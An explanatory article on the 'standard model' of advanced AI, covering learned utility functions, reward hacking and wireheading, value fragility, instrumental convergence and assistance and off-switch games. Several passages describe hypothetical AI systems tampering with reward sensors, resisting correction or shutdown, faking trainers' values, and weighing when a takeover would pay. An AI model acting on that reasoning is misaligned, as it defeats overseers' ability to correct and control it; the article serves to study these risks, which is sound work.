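# The standard model of advanced AI: intended values, a learned utility function and a policy that maximises it

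## The model: what designers want, what the machine learns, what it does

The standard model of advanced AI is a simplified account of what determines a very capable machine's actions. The designers want certain outcomes. A learning process uses evidence about what they want to produce a function that gives each outcome a numerical score, and the machine then takes the actions with the highest expected score. AI safety researchers use this model to reason about machines far more capable than people, and several of the best-known arguments for fearing such machines depend on it. Some researchers think it roughly describes future systems, while others think it is misleading because real systems are not built that way.

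The vocabulary comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose when consequences are uncertain.

### Outcomes, policies and expected utility

An outcome is a way things may turn out, described in as much detail as the chooser cares about. A utility function attaches a number to every outcome, higher for better. A policy is a rule that fixes what a machine does in each situation it may meet. Policies rarely guarantee an outcome, so to compare two of them one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability under the policy and adds up the results. The sum is the policy's expected utility:

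EU(π) = Σ P(o | π) × U(o)

Here π is the policy, o ranges over the outcomes, and P(o | π) is the probability of outcome o if the machine follows π.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Taking it has a utility of 5 whatever the weather, because the walker stays dry but encumbered. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes are still ranked in the same order, but leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 4.4 and taking it has only 4, so the walker should leave it at home.

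A utility function has to capture both the ranking of outcomes and the relative sizes of the gaps in utility between them, because those sizes determine which risks are worth taking. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves every decision unchanged. Learning a utility function from people requires more than a ranking of their preferences, because a ranking doesn't include the sizes of the gaps.

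### From intentions to a policy

Write V for the intended value function, the ranking of outcomes, with numbers, that the designers want the machine to serve. The machine has no direct access to V. It receives evidence E about V, such as people's choices, ratings, words or behaviour, and from E it forms a learned utility function U. A maximiser then picks the policy π* with the highest expected score on U:

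V → E → U → π*, where π* is the policy that maximises Σ P(o | π) × U(o)

The last step does not refer to V, but the designers will judge the result by V. The natural measure of failure is therefore regret, the expected V of the best available policy minus the expected V of π*. Regret is zero if U equals V. Otherwise U is a proxy for V, and regret depends on how the difference between them affects which policy is chosen.

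Error can enter this pipeline at three points. One is V itself, which may not capture what people want. Anyone who writes V down assumes that a single number can sum up each outcome, although people contradict themselves, disagree with one another and change their minds depending on which argument they hear first. A common reply is that some best course of action must exist, and that one can always construct a utility function that it maximises. This defends V as a mathematical object but leaves the hard part, which is finding out which course of action is best.

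U may also differ from V because the evidence is limited or the learning process misinterprets it. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train a system to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then have a powerful machine bring about as much recognised happiness as it can. The recogniser would work well in ordinary life, where nearly everything that looks like a happy human is one. But the machine would get the highest score by manufacturing vast numbers of smiling animatronic figures. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

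The animatronics also illustrate the remaining point of entry, the maximiser. It searches for outcomes that U scores highly. An outcome can score high either because it is good or because U overrates it, so a wide enough search tends to find the overrated ones, even though the maximiser adds no new mistake about values. Soares calls the result an unforeseen maximum, because the designers checked U against every outcome they could imagine and one they had not imagined scored highest. In a modest real case, the researchers Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillating circuit on physical hardware. The algorithm produced a circuit that used the board's tracks as a crude radio and amplified signals from nearby machines.

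### A railway junction

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Two trains approach a junction where an AI system controls two switches. Each train can go straight or turn. The people in charge want both to go straight, because a needless turn delays a train and the trains collide if both turn.

| Switch setting | Human value (V) | Learned value (U) |
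|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Three of the four learned scores are exactly right, but the maximiser selects the largest number in the right-hand column, 1.0, which makes the trains crash. Regret is 0.9, the largest loss this junction allows. A machine that set the switches at random would have averaged 0.5.

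The damage here comes more from how the error changes the ranking of outcomes than from its size. An error ruins the result only when it lifts a bad outcome above all the good ones. If the machine had scored the crash at 0.8, it would still have been very wrong about crashes, but it would have sent both trains straight, with no regret. If it had scored the best setting at 0.5 instead of 0.9, it would have turned train 2 and lost 0.2.

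How hard the machine searches matters too. Cross and colleagues define an optimiser as anything that shifts probability towards high-scoring states as its power grows, and one of their examples, the Boltzmann optimiser, makes each state's probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(k × score), where k is the optimising power. At k = 0 the machine changes nothing, and as k grows it approaches a pure maximiser. If all four settings start out equally likely, the formula gives these averages for human value:

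| Optimising power k | Average V when the target is V | Average V when the target is U |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

"Optimisation pressure" usually means how hard and how widely a system searches for high-scoring options. When the pressure is light, the trains' owners miss some improvement because of the faulty target but end up almost no worse off than they started. They lose nearly everything if the system pursues the same target, with the same single mistake, under heavy pressure.

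The junction example shows that a nearly correct U *can* be disastrous, but not how likely that is, because its single error is where it does the most harm. Suppose instead that one of the four scores is picked at random and replaced with a random number between 0 and 1. The machine then chooses the crash only if the crash's score is the one picked (one chance in four) and the new number exceeds 0.9 (one in ten), which happens about 2.5% of the time.

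This is less reassuring when there are more switches. Ten switches have 1,024 settings. If a quarter of those have random scores and the best correctly scored setting scores 0.9, the chance that none of the 256 random scores beats it is well under one in a billion. The maximiser will almost certainly pick a setting that U scores wrongly, and that setting's true value could be anything. This example assumes that learning errors behave like independent random numbers, and much of the disagreement about the standard model is about whether real ones do.

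### Where the parts came from

The model has no single inventor, but its modern notion of utility goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Their theorem imposes a few conditions on a person's preferences over gambles. The person can compare any two gambles, and if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. In that case, some gamble that yields either A or C is exactly as good to them as B. Mixing the same third prospect into two gambles, in the same proportion, does not reverse their preference between them. Anyone whose preferences meet these conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (2018), a computer-checked version of the proof, confirms that the conditions are necessary and sufficient for such a function to exist.

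The "as if" matters because the theorem concerns patterns of preference. A chooser can meet its conditions without storing a list of numbers or running a search. Von Neumann and Morgenstern were cautious about putting numbers on satisfaction. Early in the book they acknowledged that the difficulties were well known, and they assumed that everyone in the economy simply wants money so that they could get on with their main problem.

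The idealised maximiser is AIXI, an agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. AIXI acts in steps and receives an observation and a numerical reward at each one. Its utility is the sum of all the rewards it will ever receive. If AIXI had a correct model of its environment, it could compute the expected sum for every policy and choose the policy with the highest. It has no such model, so it considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, discards those that conflict with its observations, and gives exponentially more weight to shorter programs. It then chooses the policy with the highest weighted average of expected reward across the remaining environments.

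No computer can carry out this calculation in full. AIXI defines optimal behaviour, and only cruder approximations of it can be run. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, reports one that learned Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses AIXI as the upper bound of its measure of intelligence, though AIXI is best only on average over all computable environments, and other agents can outperform it in particular ones.

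AIXI's objective comes from outside, through the reward signal. In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey argued that an agent built to maximise reward has a goal that does not match human goals, and so will often work against people. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with a chess program that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately clever program tries to win, but a much cleverer one could rewire its sensors so that they always report 1, which is known as wireheading. An agent whose utility function covers states of the board has no such incentive, because altering the sensors does not change the board. However, somebody has to write that utility function, which is easy for chess but not for a goal like "make humans happy".

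Dewey's answer was the value learner, an agent that starts without knowing its utility function and treats its experience as evidence about it. It holds a set of candidate utility functions U₁, U₂ and so on, each with a probability, and it picks the action a that maximises

Σ P(h | a) × [ Σ P(Uᵢ | h) × Uᵢ(h) ]

h is a complete history of what the agent does and observes. The inner sum averages the history's value over the candidate utility functions, weighting each by its probability given that history. The outer sum weights each history by its probability given the action.

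Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to throw out a pile of papers, and it has two candidate utility functions, both of which score leaving the papers at 0. On the first, the owner wants a clear desk, and throwing them out scores 10. On the second, the papers matter, and throwing them out scores −50. If the first has a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2, throwing them out averages 8 − 10 = −2, so the robot leaves the papers alone, although the likelier candidate favours disposal. At 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 9 − 5 = 4, and the robot throws them out. This average plays the part of U in the pipeline. Each utility function has an arbitrary unit, so adding them together also requires a decision about how many points on one scale equal a point on the other.

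The agent's actions also influence the evidence it will see, which creates a further problem. Everitt and Hutter proved that if the evidence is a reward signal, and nothing else constrains the agent, the value learner's formula reduces to expected reward, and wireheading is as attractive as before. They proposed barring actions whose predicted rewards disagree with the agent's current beliefs about the true utility function. Among the permitted actions, the agent cannot expect to shift those beliefs in a convenient direction, so it has no reason to tamper with the signal. They left open how to set up the initial beliefs robustly.

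The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the problem to a wide readership. Bostrom called it the value-loading problem, meaning the problem of how to get human values into a machine as its goals. Bostrom imagined values written on a sheet of paper and sealed in an envelope, and a machine whose goal is to realise whatever the paper describes. The machine's estimate of what the paper describes changes, but its goal stays the same. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) uses "value loading" and "value learning" as names for the same thing, and "value learning" became the usual name.

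Rohin Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) combines these parts. Shah considers an AI that maximises the expected value of a utility function. People may write the function by hand or the system may learn it from data, but it "must be an explicit part of the AI". "Ambitious" means that the function should capture what humans care about well enough for the machine to serve them better than they could serve themselves, whereas a system that imitates people can at best match them. Shah does not defend the model but adopts it "by fiat", noting that others justify it by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, by AIXI, or as the natural idealisation of reinforcement learning.

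The essay also assumes unlimited computing power and data, including the ability to place people in simulated worlds with false memories and watch what they do. This sets aside several practical problems, such as a machine acting on U before it has finished learning, or U becoming inaccurate when circumstances change. Shah made these simplifications to prepare for a sceptical argument. *Value Learning*, the series that includes the essay, goes on to argue that the ambitious version is very hard, and then reconsiders why anyone should expect a utility function at all.

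### A wider use of the name

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who made the phrase "standard model" familiar, uses it more broadly. In *If We Succeed* (Russell 2022), it covers any machine that optimises a fixed, known objective: "we define the objectives and the machine does the rest". A route planner that minimises travel time and a reinforcement learner with a hand-written reward both fit this definition. It doesn't require the machine to learn its objective from people. Russell adds that control theorists, statisticians and economists work the same way, each with some quantity to minimise or maximise.

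The pipeline from V to π* is the special case of Russell's standard model in which the objective is learned. It still fits his definition if the designers train U, freeze it and give it to a maximiser, because the machine then has a fixed objective. Russell instead proposes a machine that remains uncertain about the objective while it acts, and Dewey's value learner already partly fits this proposal.

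### The nearest thing in present practice

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the training method closest to the pipeline. Developers start with a language model that has already learned to predict text. The model produces several responses to the same request, and people mark which they prefer. A second network, the reward model, then learns to score responses so that the gap between two scores predicts the human choice. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is A's score minus B's. A gap of 1 means that about 73% of choices favour A, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. The scores therefore show how much better one response is, as well as which is better, on the assumption that people disagree more often when two responses are close in quality. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language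 model so that its responses score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

What the raters and developers want stands in for V, the comparisons are E, the reward model is U, and the adjusted language model is the policy. Cross and colleagues say the rankings give the AI "a partial encoding of human values".

Training with a reward model fits the standard model only loosely. A reward model scores pieces of text, whereas U in the standard model scores outcomes in the world. Training adjusts a network towards higher scores without searching through all possible policies, and the penalty for drifting is meant to limit how far the network changes. The released product normally includes only the policy, without the reward model. Whether that policy contains anything like a utility function of its own is an open question that the training procedure does not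 settle. Developers also train models on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that passes its tests, and there the objective is hand-written in Russell's sense.

The term "value function" causes confusion because it has two meanings. In writing on AI safety it often means what people care about, as in the "human value function" of the railway example. In reinforcement learning it means the total reward an agent can expect from some point onwards. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) uses it in the second sense, for the expected sum of future rewards under a policy. The two quantities differ whenever something is useful without being good in itself. For a traveller, a train ticket has a high expected future reward because it leads to a journey, but it has almost no value in itself. Calling the reinforcement-learning quantity "expected future reward" avoids the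 confusion and leaves V for what people want for its own sake.

A learning system can make the same mistake. If people rate situations by what they lead to, and the system treats those ratings as a measure of what people want for its own sake, it will learn to collect tickets. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a small model problem in which the human's judgements follow expected future reward, but a standard algorithm treats them as reward. It proves that the policy that maximises the learned reward earns a true reward of −1. In that example, confusing means with ends even slightly causes severe misalignment.

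## The view that a slightly wrong utility function ruins the future

On the most pessimistic reading of the standard model, people should expect an outcome like the crash at the railway junction from any sufficiently capable machine. If U lacked even one important part of V, a machine that could reshape the world would produce a future almost worthless by human standards. The best-known statement of this view is *Value is Fragile*, a 2009 essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky wrote that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that steer it inherit human morals in detail, along with the principles people use to revise those morals.

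### A future without novelty

The essay's main example is boredom, the human dislike of doing the same thing over and over. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks this dislike. It designs the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time.

Suppose a machine has 1,000 slots to fill and 1,000 different experiences to put in them. The best experience is worth 10 points, the next 9.999, and so on down to 9.001. Human values, V, count an experience only the first time it occurs, whereas the machine's utility function, U, counts it every time. Using each experience once scores about 9,500 on both functions. Repeating the best one 1,000 times scores 10,000 on U and 10 on V, so a machine that maximises U gives up 99.9% of V to raise its own score by 5%. Filling the slots at random would also repeat some experiences, but it would still score about 6,000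 on V.

Yudkowsky gives two more examples of such omissions. A mind might value the feelings people enjoy but not the things those feelings are about. It would feel that it had made a great discovery or helped a friend, and would do neither. Or a machine might value everything people value except subjective experience, and make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky was not sure that this last case is possible. Yudkowsky also says that some omissions would leave much of the value intact, though more than one would destroy it on its own, so the claim is narrower than people sometimes take it to be. *In Praise of Boredom*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, says that losing any one of sympathy, boredom and consciousness would remove most of the value the future could have. A programmer who noticed that boredom was missing and added a penalty for repetition would still have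 to specify which repetitions count, since, as the essay notes, nobody wants to get bored with breathing.

One response is that a galaxy full of strange beings with their own goals might be wonderful, and that it is only prejudice to insist on a human one. Yudkowsky agrees that a good future may well contain such beings, but argues that the wish for a varied, conscious, surprising universe is itself a human value. A machine that maximises paperclips has no reason to create such a universe and will not produce one by accident.

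### What the argument needs

The argument has three premises, and each could fail without the others.

This view depends on human values having many parts that do not follow from one another. If a dislike of repetition followed from intelligence, an intelligent mind without it would soon acquire it. Yudkowsky grants that any efficient learner has a reason to try new things, since it may find something better. But once it is unlikely to find anything better, an efficient learner would repeat the best option found so far, whereas humans would still get bored and want something new. Yudkowsky's explanation is that evolution made people value some behaviours for their own sake because those behaviours once helped people to reproduce. A mind with a different history would have no reason to share those values.

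The argument also depends on the claim that a maximiser will push whatever U leaves out to an extreme. This can happen even if U doesn't penalise the missing value, because the maximiser will divert the time, matter and energy that would serve that value to something U counts.

A more abstract version is called "extremal Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure of a goal tends to stop tracking it once the measure becomes the target. U and V may be correlated among ordinary outcomes, because the evidence used to learn U came from those outcomes. This version assumes that the correlation disappears among the extreme outcomes a powerful search can reach, so that a top score on U there is no evidence of a high V. The chosen outcome is then worth about as much to people as one picked at random from everything physically possible, and most random arrangements of matter contain nothing that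 anyone would value. If the correlation only weakens, a high U still makes a fairly high V more likely, and the conclusion is much less dramatic.

Finally, the error has to last. This premise is usually supported by instrumental convergence, the idea that machines with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists self-preservation, keeping one's current goals, improving one's own thinking, and acquiring better technology and more resources. The second of these would make the error last. If people offer to replace U with V, the machine uses U to evaluate the offer, and accepting scores badly because a successor that pursued V would do less for U. Nor would a superintelligent machine realise that its utility function was wrong and rewrite it, since it has no other standard by which to judge U. Yudkowsky argues that once human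 values have lost their influence over whatever controls the future, nothing will be left that wants to restore them.

Wanting resources creates conflict even between agents whose goals look compatible. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of gaps in the argument for existential risk from AI, Grace (2022) imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. A world of red cubes would satisfy both, but each might fail for lack of energy, so each has a reason to take the other's supply.

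Philosophers have challenged this premise. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) formalised it using decision theory and found that it contains some truth but may have little predictive use, because one often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing the agent's final goals. Tarsney thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which is the case Yudkowsky has in mind. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines the leading defences of the premise, including several mathematical theorems, and concludes that none supports a claim strong enough to show that power-seeking machines threaten humanity.

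The premise also depends on how far into the future U extends. Grace points out that someone who mainly wants to win a timed game of chess has no reason to use up the clock gathering resources that would make them a better player. If U covers only the next hour, the machine may still do something bad in that hour, but people can correct it afterwards.

### Slightly different values

Each of Yudkowsky's examples removes a whole value. In 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defined value fragility to cover any small difference in values. It is the claim that if two agents' values still differ slightly after each has thought them through, a future shaped by very intense optimisation for one agent's values will, by default, be worth little by the other's.

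This definition isn't restricted to machines. If it holds in general, one thoughtful person's ideal future should be nearly worthless to their neighbour, unless careful thought leads both to exactly the same values. Carlsmith suspects that it often would for very similar people, and would not be surprised to find other people's ideal futures very good. Grace argues similarly that human values cover a range, and that even one person might end up in different parts of it depending on how their thinking went. A machine whose values fell within that range would be no worse, on average, than handing the future to some other human. A defender of fragility can answer that people share the parts of human values that matter most, such as boredom and sympathy, and that a machine might not. But then the danger comes from missing one of those parts, and a slight difference in values is not enough to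 ruin the future.

Carlsmith also worries that the standard image of a paperclip maximiser biases the discussion. Paperclips and human flourishing are very different goals, so even half-hearted pursuit of one does nothing for the other. By contrast, an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest, but has a slightly distorted idea of each, would ordinarily behave much like an AI with the right ideas. Enough optimisation pressure might make their behaviour diverge, but Carlsmith regards how much it would take as an open question.

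Some value systems are not fragile, such as those with goals that are easy to satisfy. A universe full of paperclips is a complete success both for an agent that wants at least one paperclip and for an agent that wants as many as possible. The first agent therefore loses nothing if the second takes over, but the second would lose out if the first did. An agent that needs only one paperclip leaves nearly everything else free for other uses, although a strict maximiser might keep using resources to become more certain that its paperclip exists.

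Fragility can also fail if an agent cares, at least a little, about how things go by the other's standards. Whether a little is enough depends on how utility grows with resources. Suppose a machine divides everything it controls between its own project and human flourishing, with a weight of 0.99 on its project and 0.01 on people. If utility rises in proportion to resources, the machine gives people nothing, because each unit of resources adds more utility when it goes to the project. If utility rises with the logarithm of resources, so that each doubling adds the same amount, the best division gives people 1%. That share of a galaxy could support a flourishing civilisation, provided that its members do not need more. Carlsmith adds that the machine would have to know how to help people by their own standards, which brings back the problem of learning V.

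The last exception is for values that are mainly about preventing bad things. A universe of paperclips contains no suffering, so someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering can find it acceptable, even if other people find it pointless.

Carlsmith's analysis also implies that value fragility, which people often treat as the reason to expect a machine to seize control, matters more when success is uncertain. If seizing control is very easy, fragility is unnecessary, because even a machine that regards a human-run world as 99% as good as its ideal can gain the last 1%. In an example where a successful takeover is worth 1 to the machine and a failed one 0, a machine that values a human-run world at 0.99 gains by trying only if its chance of success exceeds 99%. If value fragility makes that world worth 0.01, a chance above 1% is enough. Carlsmith therefore puts some hope in credible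 promises to share power with AI systems, which would make a peaceful outcome worth more to them.

### Generated faces

Even if a slight error can ruin the future, training may rarely produce that kind of error. Cross and colleagues, who devised the railway junction, also studied a continuously varying world in which U passes a test if it stays within a chosen tolerance of V nearly everywhere. However strict the test, some function passes it and still leads a maximiser to the worst state in the world. They build one by copying V and adding a thin spike at the worst state, high enough to make that state the maximum. They call this function unnatural, and expect the most natural functions that pass a strict test to serve people well.

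Turning that expectation into a probability requires an assumption about which functions training tends to produce. An obvious one is that it tends to produce simple functions, since there is evidence that networks are biased towards them. But the probability then depends on the language used to measure simplicity, and a suitable choice of language can make it as large or as small as one likes.

Grace's case for optimism relies on what networks have already learned. Grace argues that Yudkowsky's examples show only that value does not survive "having components of it moved to zero". By the same reasoning human faces are fragile, because a face without a nose is badly wrong, yet networks that learn from photographs do not leave out noses. Grace showed eight unselected images from a website of computer-generated faces and noted that almost none of the site's faces were obviously misshapen, though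 one had once come out as neon green goo. A philosopher writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, but a network with plenty of examples makes smaller and subtler errors. Grace asks for a description of a utility function that is close enough to V that a well-trained system might have it, and yet disastrous. Grace doubts that valuing satisfaction slightly too much relative to joy would qualify.

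Nate Soares replied that the analogy would be reassuring only if the image that scored highest as a face looked human, which he said it does not. When researchers adjust an image to make part of a network respond as strongly as possible, they often get noise and meaningless fine patterns.

Critics of Soares answered that nobody generates faces that way. The website used a network made of a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell those images from photographs. Visitors saw samples from the generator. Setting the random numbers to zero gives the generator's most typical image, and even that is an ordinary face. To get a monstrous image, someone has to search for whatever the discriminator scores highest.

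Grace's evidence counts against the idea that a learning process will drop whole components of a complicated human concept, as people do when they write definitions. Soares's point is that it does not show the learned concept is safe to maximise. A generator has to produce typical faces, whereas a utility function has to rank outcomes correctly even under a powerful search that tends to find its errors. U could be accurate about every typical outcome and still misrank the ones such a search finds.

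The critics show that a system can make good use of a learned concept without searching for the option that scores highest. This gives reason to doubt that advanced AI will have a maximiser, but Soares's point still applies to any system that does. Soares's defenders doubt that sampling can replace maximising for long. A typical essay is of little use to someone who wants an excellent one, and many good futures would look very untypical today. Some intermediate designs use a generator to sample realistic plans and a score to steer it towards better ones. When researchers give the score more weight, the plans score higher but become less realistic.

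The face analogy also doesn't show that a machine that knows human values will pursue them. Many pessimists expect a superintelligent machine to understand V very well, but they think this understanding would be part of its knowledge of the world, like its knowledge of chemistry, and would leave U unchanged. Grace accepts a version of this worry. Training might accidentally produce a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the values its trainers want. Its real values could then be almost anything, and good performance on examples would be little evidence of what they were.

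### What counts as a small error

The alignment researcher Alex Turner, reviewing an earlier essay of Grace's on the same theme, argued that both sides were debating an incomplete claim. He treats fragility as a measure of sensitivity, meaning how much the value of the final outcome changes when something at the start changes. Whether value is fragile therefore depends on what changes and what happens next. Altering the utility function of an all-powerful maximiser is a different test from altering the training data of a system that people can still retrain, or from giving the same flawed U to a machine that optimises only mildly. Someone who expects a single maximiser to take over quickly will say that value is fragile, while someone who expects many partly aligned systems under continual correction will say that it isn't, though the two may agree about human values and disagree only about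 the future of AI.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected that building a whole scenario into the definition of fragility would make the concept less useful, because people could no longer study it once and apply the result to many scenarios. He proposed asking instead which measure of distance between value systems makes human values fragile. Two utility functions may look close to a person but be far apart in a network's internal representation, or the reverse. Each scenario then supplies its own measure. In a sudden takeover, closeness depends on which things the AI's concepts group together. In a world of competing AI-run companies, outcomes with similar profits might count as close.

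Wentworth sketched a toy version, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose that, near the best possible outcome, V falls by 100 times the square of any error in x and by 0.01 times the square of any error in y. An error of 0.1 in x then lowers V by 1, while an equal error in y lowers it by only 0.0001, a ten-thousandfold difference between two errors that could both be called "small". Whether value is fragile therefore depends on which variables learning tends to get wrong. It also depends on which outcomes the machine can reach, since errors about x are harmless if nothing the machine can do changes x.

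This partly settles the disagreement, since Turner agreed that the objection was basically about comparing U and V over the reachable outcomes. It is still unclear which measure fits a trained network. Rohin Shah, whose essay on ambitious value learning supplied much of the pipeline, suggested that networks are good at learning such measures from data, and predicted that vision models with richer training would arrive at roughly the human concept of a tree. Wentworth accepted that for trees but not for values, because nobody knows how to define the right measure for values or how to check that a network has learned it. Wentworth argued that an engineer building the world's longest bridge would not rely on the fact that earlier bridges had stayed up. Evidence that networks usually learn human concepts would therefore support Shah's forecast without providing the guarantee Wentworth wanted.

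### Near misses

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, argues that a better approximation to V can do harm rather than merely fail to help, because an almost correct U could lead to a worse future than a completely unrelated one. Tomasik calls this a near miss.

The simplest case is a reversed sign. A machine has a perfect copy of V, but a fault makes it maximise −V. It then pursues the worst outcome by human values, and the more accurately its designers captured those values, the more accurately it identifies that outcome. A paperclip maximiser, by contrast, would not torment anybody as an end in itself. Reversing the sign is a tiny change to the program that makes the largest possible change to the ranking of outcomes, which illustrates Wentworth's point about distance.

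Tomasik treats the reversed sign as a toy example. Error-correcting memory can fix errors caused by cosmic rays, and separate teams could check one another's specifications. But people make mistakes of this form. In 2016 an aide to Hillary Clinton's campaign meant to call a fraudulent email "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and the attackers got into the account of John Podesta, the campaign's chairman. A reply of gibberish would have done less damage. In a milder and perhaps more realistic case, people ask a machine to fill the universe with happy minds, but its model of a happy mind is slightly wrong. It creates enormous numbers of beings with severe depression or other disorders. Their suffering would be far less concentrated than under a reversed sign, because the machine is not optimising for it.

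How much this matters depends on what one values. Suppose that the default future would contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. For someone who cares only about suffering, teaching a machine to prevent it can remove at most that millionth, while a reversed sign would add nearly all the suffering that is possible. The attempt is then harmful on balance if the chance of a reversal is above about one in a million. For someone who wants to create happiness, success would gain far more than a reversal could take away, because the default future contains little happiness compared with what is possible. Value fragility therefore threatens people who care only about suffering the least, since they can accept a universe of paperclips, but they have the most to fear from a near miss.

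The one-in-a-million figure is an illustration, and Tomasik does not conclude that near misses are worse overall. A maximiser with goals unrelated to human values might simulate suffering creatures if that helped with some calculation, while a nearly aligned one might avoid the worst agonies. Tomasik expects the risk of a near miss to be close to zero if nobody tries to align AI, to rise as the attempts improve, and to fall to zero again when they succeed completely. More alignment research could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the field has passed the peak. Tomasik suggests working on near misses directly, for example by keeping a machine's design far from any design that would aim at the worst outcomes.

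## The view that the machine must stay uncertain about its objective

If a slightly wrong U can ruin the future, Russell thinks the mistake is to fix U at all before the machine acts, not just to get it wrong. On his account, the standard model took a sensible definition of human intelligence, the ability to achieve one's own objectives, and applied it to machines, which are supposed to achieve people's objectives instead. People can't specify those objectives completely. Russell points out that in stories about genies the third wish is always to undo the first two. A machine that maximises a fixed U wouldn't let its owners undo its work, because that would lower its score.

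Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* proposes three principles instead. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. At first it is uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour, which for Russell includes commands, requests, permissions, failures to act, and the objects and institutions people have made. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses the same principles to state the alignment problem formally. Compared with Dewey's value learner, the main addition is a person who responds to the machine while it acts.

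### A game with one shared payoff

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave this idea a mathematical form that researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world. At the start, chance picks a state of the world and a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. Both players know how likely each θ was, but only the human sees which one came up. On every turn both of them act, and both receive the same payoff:

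R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the current state, a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions, and R is the human's actual reward. The robot watches what the human does and updates its probabilities for θ.

As in Bostrom's sealed envelope example, learning changes the robot's estimate of what its owner wants but not the robot's goal. A robot that observes its owner every morning should learn that the owner wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself.

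The human has a reason to teach the robot because they share the payoff. In an example from the same paper, a human makes two items of office supplies, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. If she considered only her own two items, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that initially knew nothing about her tastes, and assumed she was simply making what she valued most, would infer that she probably likes paperclips much better. It would make 90 of them, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each, and the robot takes this as a sign that she is nearly indifferent, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, in general, acting as an expert would act alone is not the best way to teach a robot.

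### Why the machine must be able to learn more

Uncertainty about θ does not change what the machine does if the machine can never reduce that uncertainty. The household robot left the owner's papers alone because the utility of throwing them out averaged −2. A robot that was certain of its utility function, and whose function gave throwing them out a utility of −2, would also leave them alone.

The two robots behave differently once they can ask the owner whether to throw the papers out. The uncertain robot expects the owner to agree with probability 0.8, which would be worth 10. If the owner disagrees, it leaves the papers alone, which is worth 0, so asking is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. At a probability of 0.9, asking is worth 9, compared with 4 for throwing the papers out without asking. The robot with a fixed score gains nothing by asking, because no answer can change the score. Russell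 therefore identifies the main difference between the two models as the flow of information about preferences from people to the machine while it is running.

### The off-switch game

A machine that could stop people from switching it off is a more important case than one asking permission about a pile of papers, where asking is harmless enough. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead, so a machine with a goal has a reason to resist being switched off even if it has no survival instinct.

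*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analysed a robot that has a plan but does not know what the plan is worth to a human. The robot can bypass the human and act at once. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the plan and defer to the human, who can switch it off or let it go ahead.

Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to its plan being worth +10 and 0.4 to its being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the human knows which case holds and judges correctly, the plan goes ahead only when it is good, so deferring to the human has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore does best by leaving its off switch working, even though it estimates that the plan is probably good.

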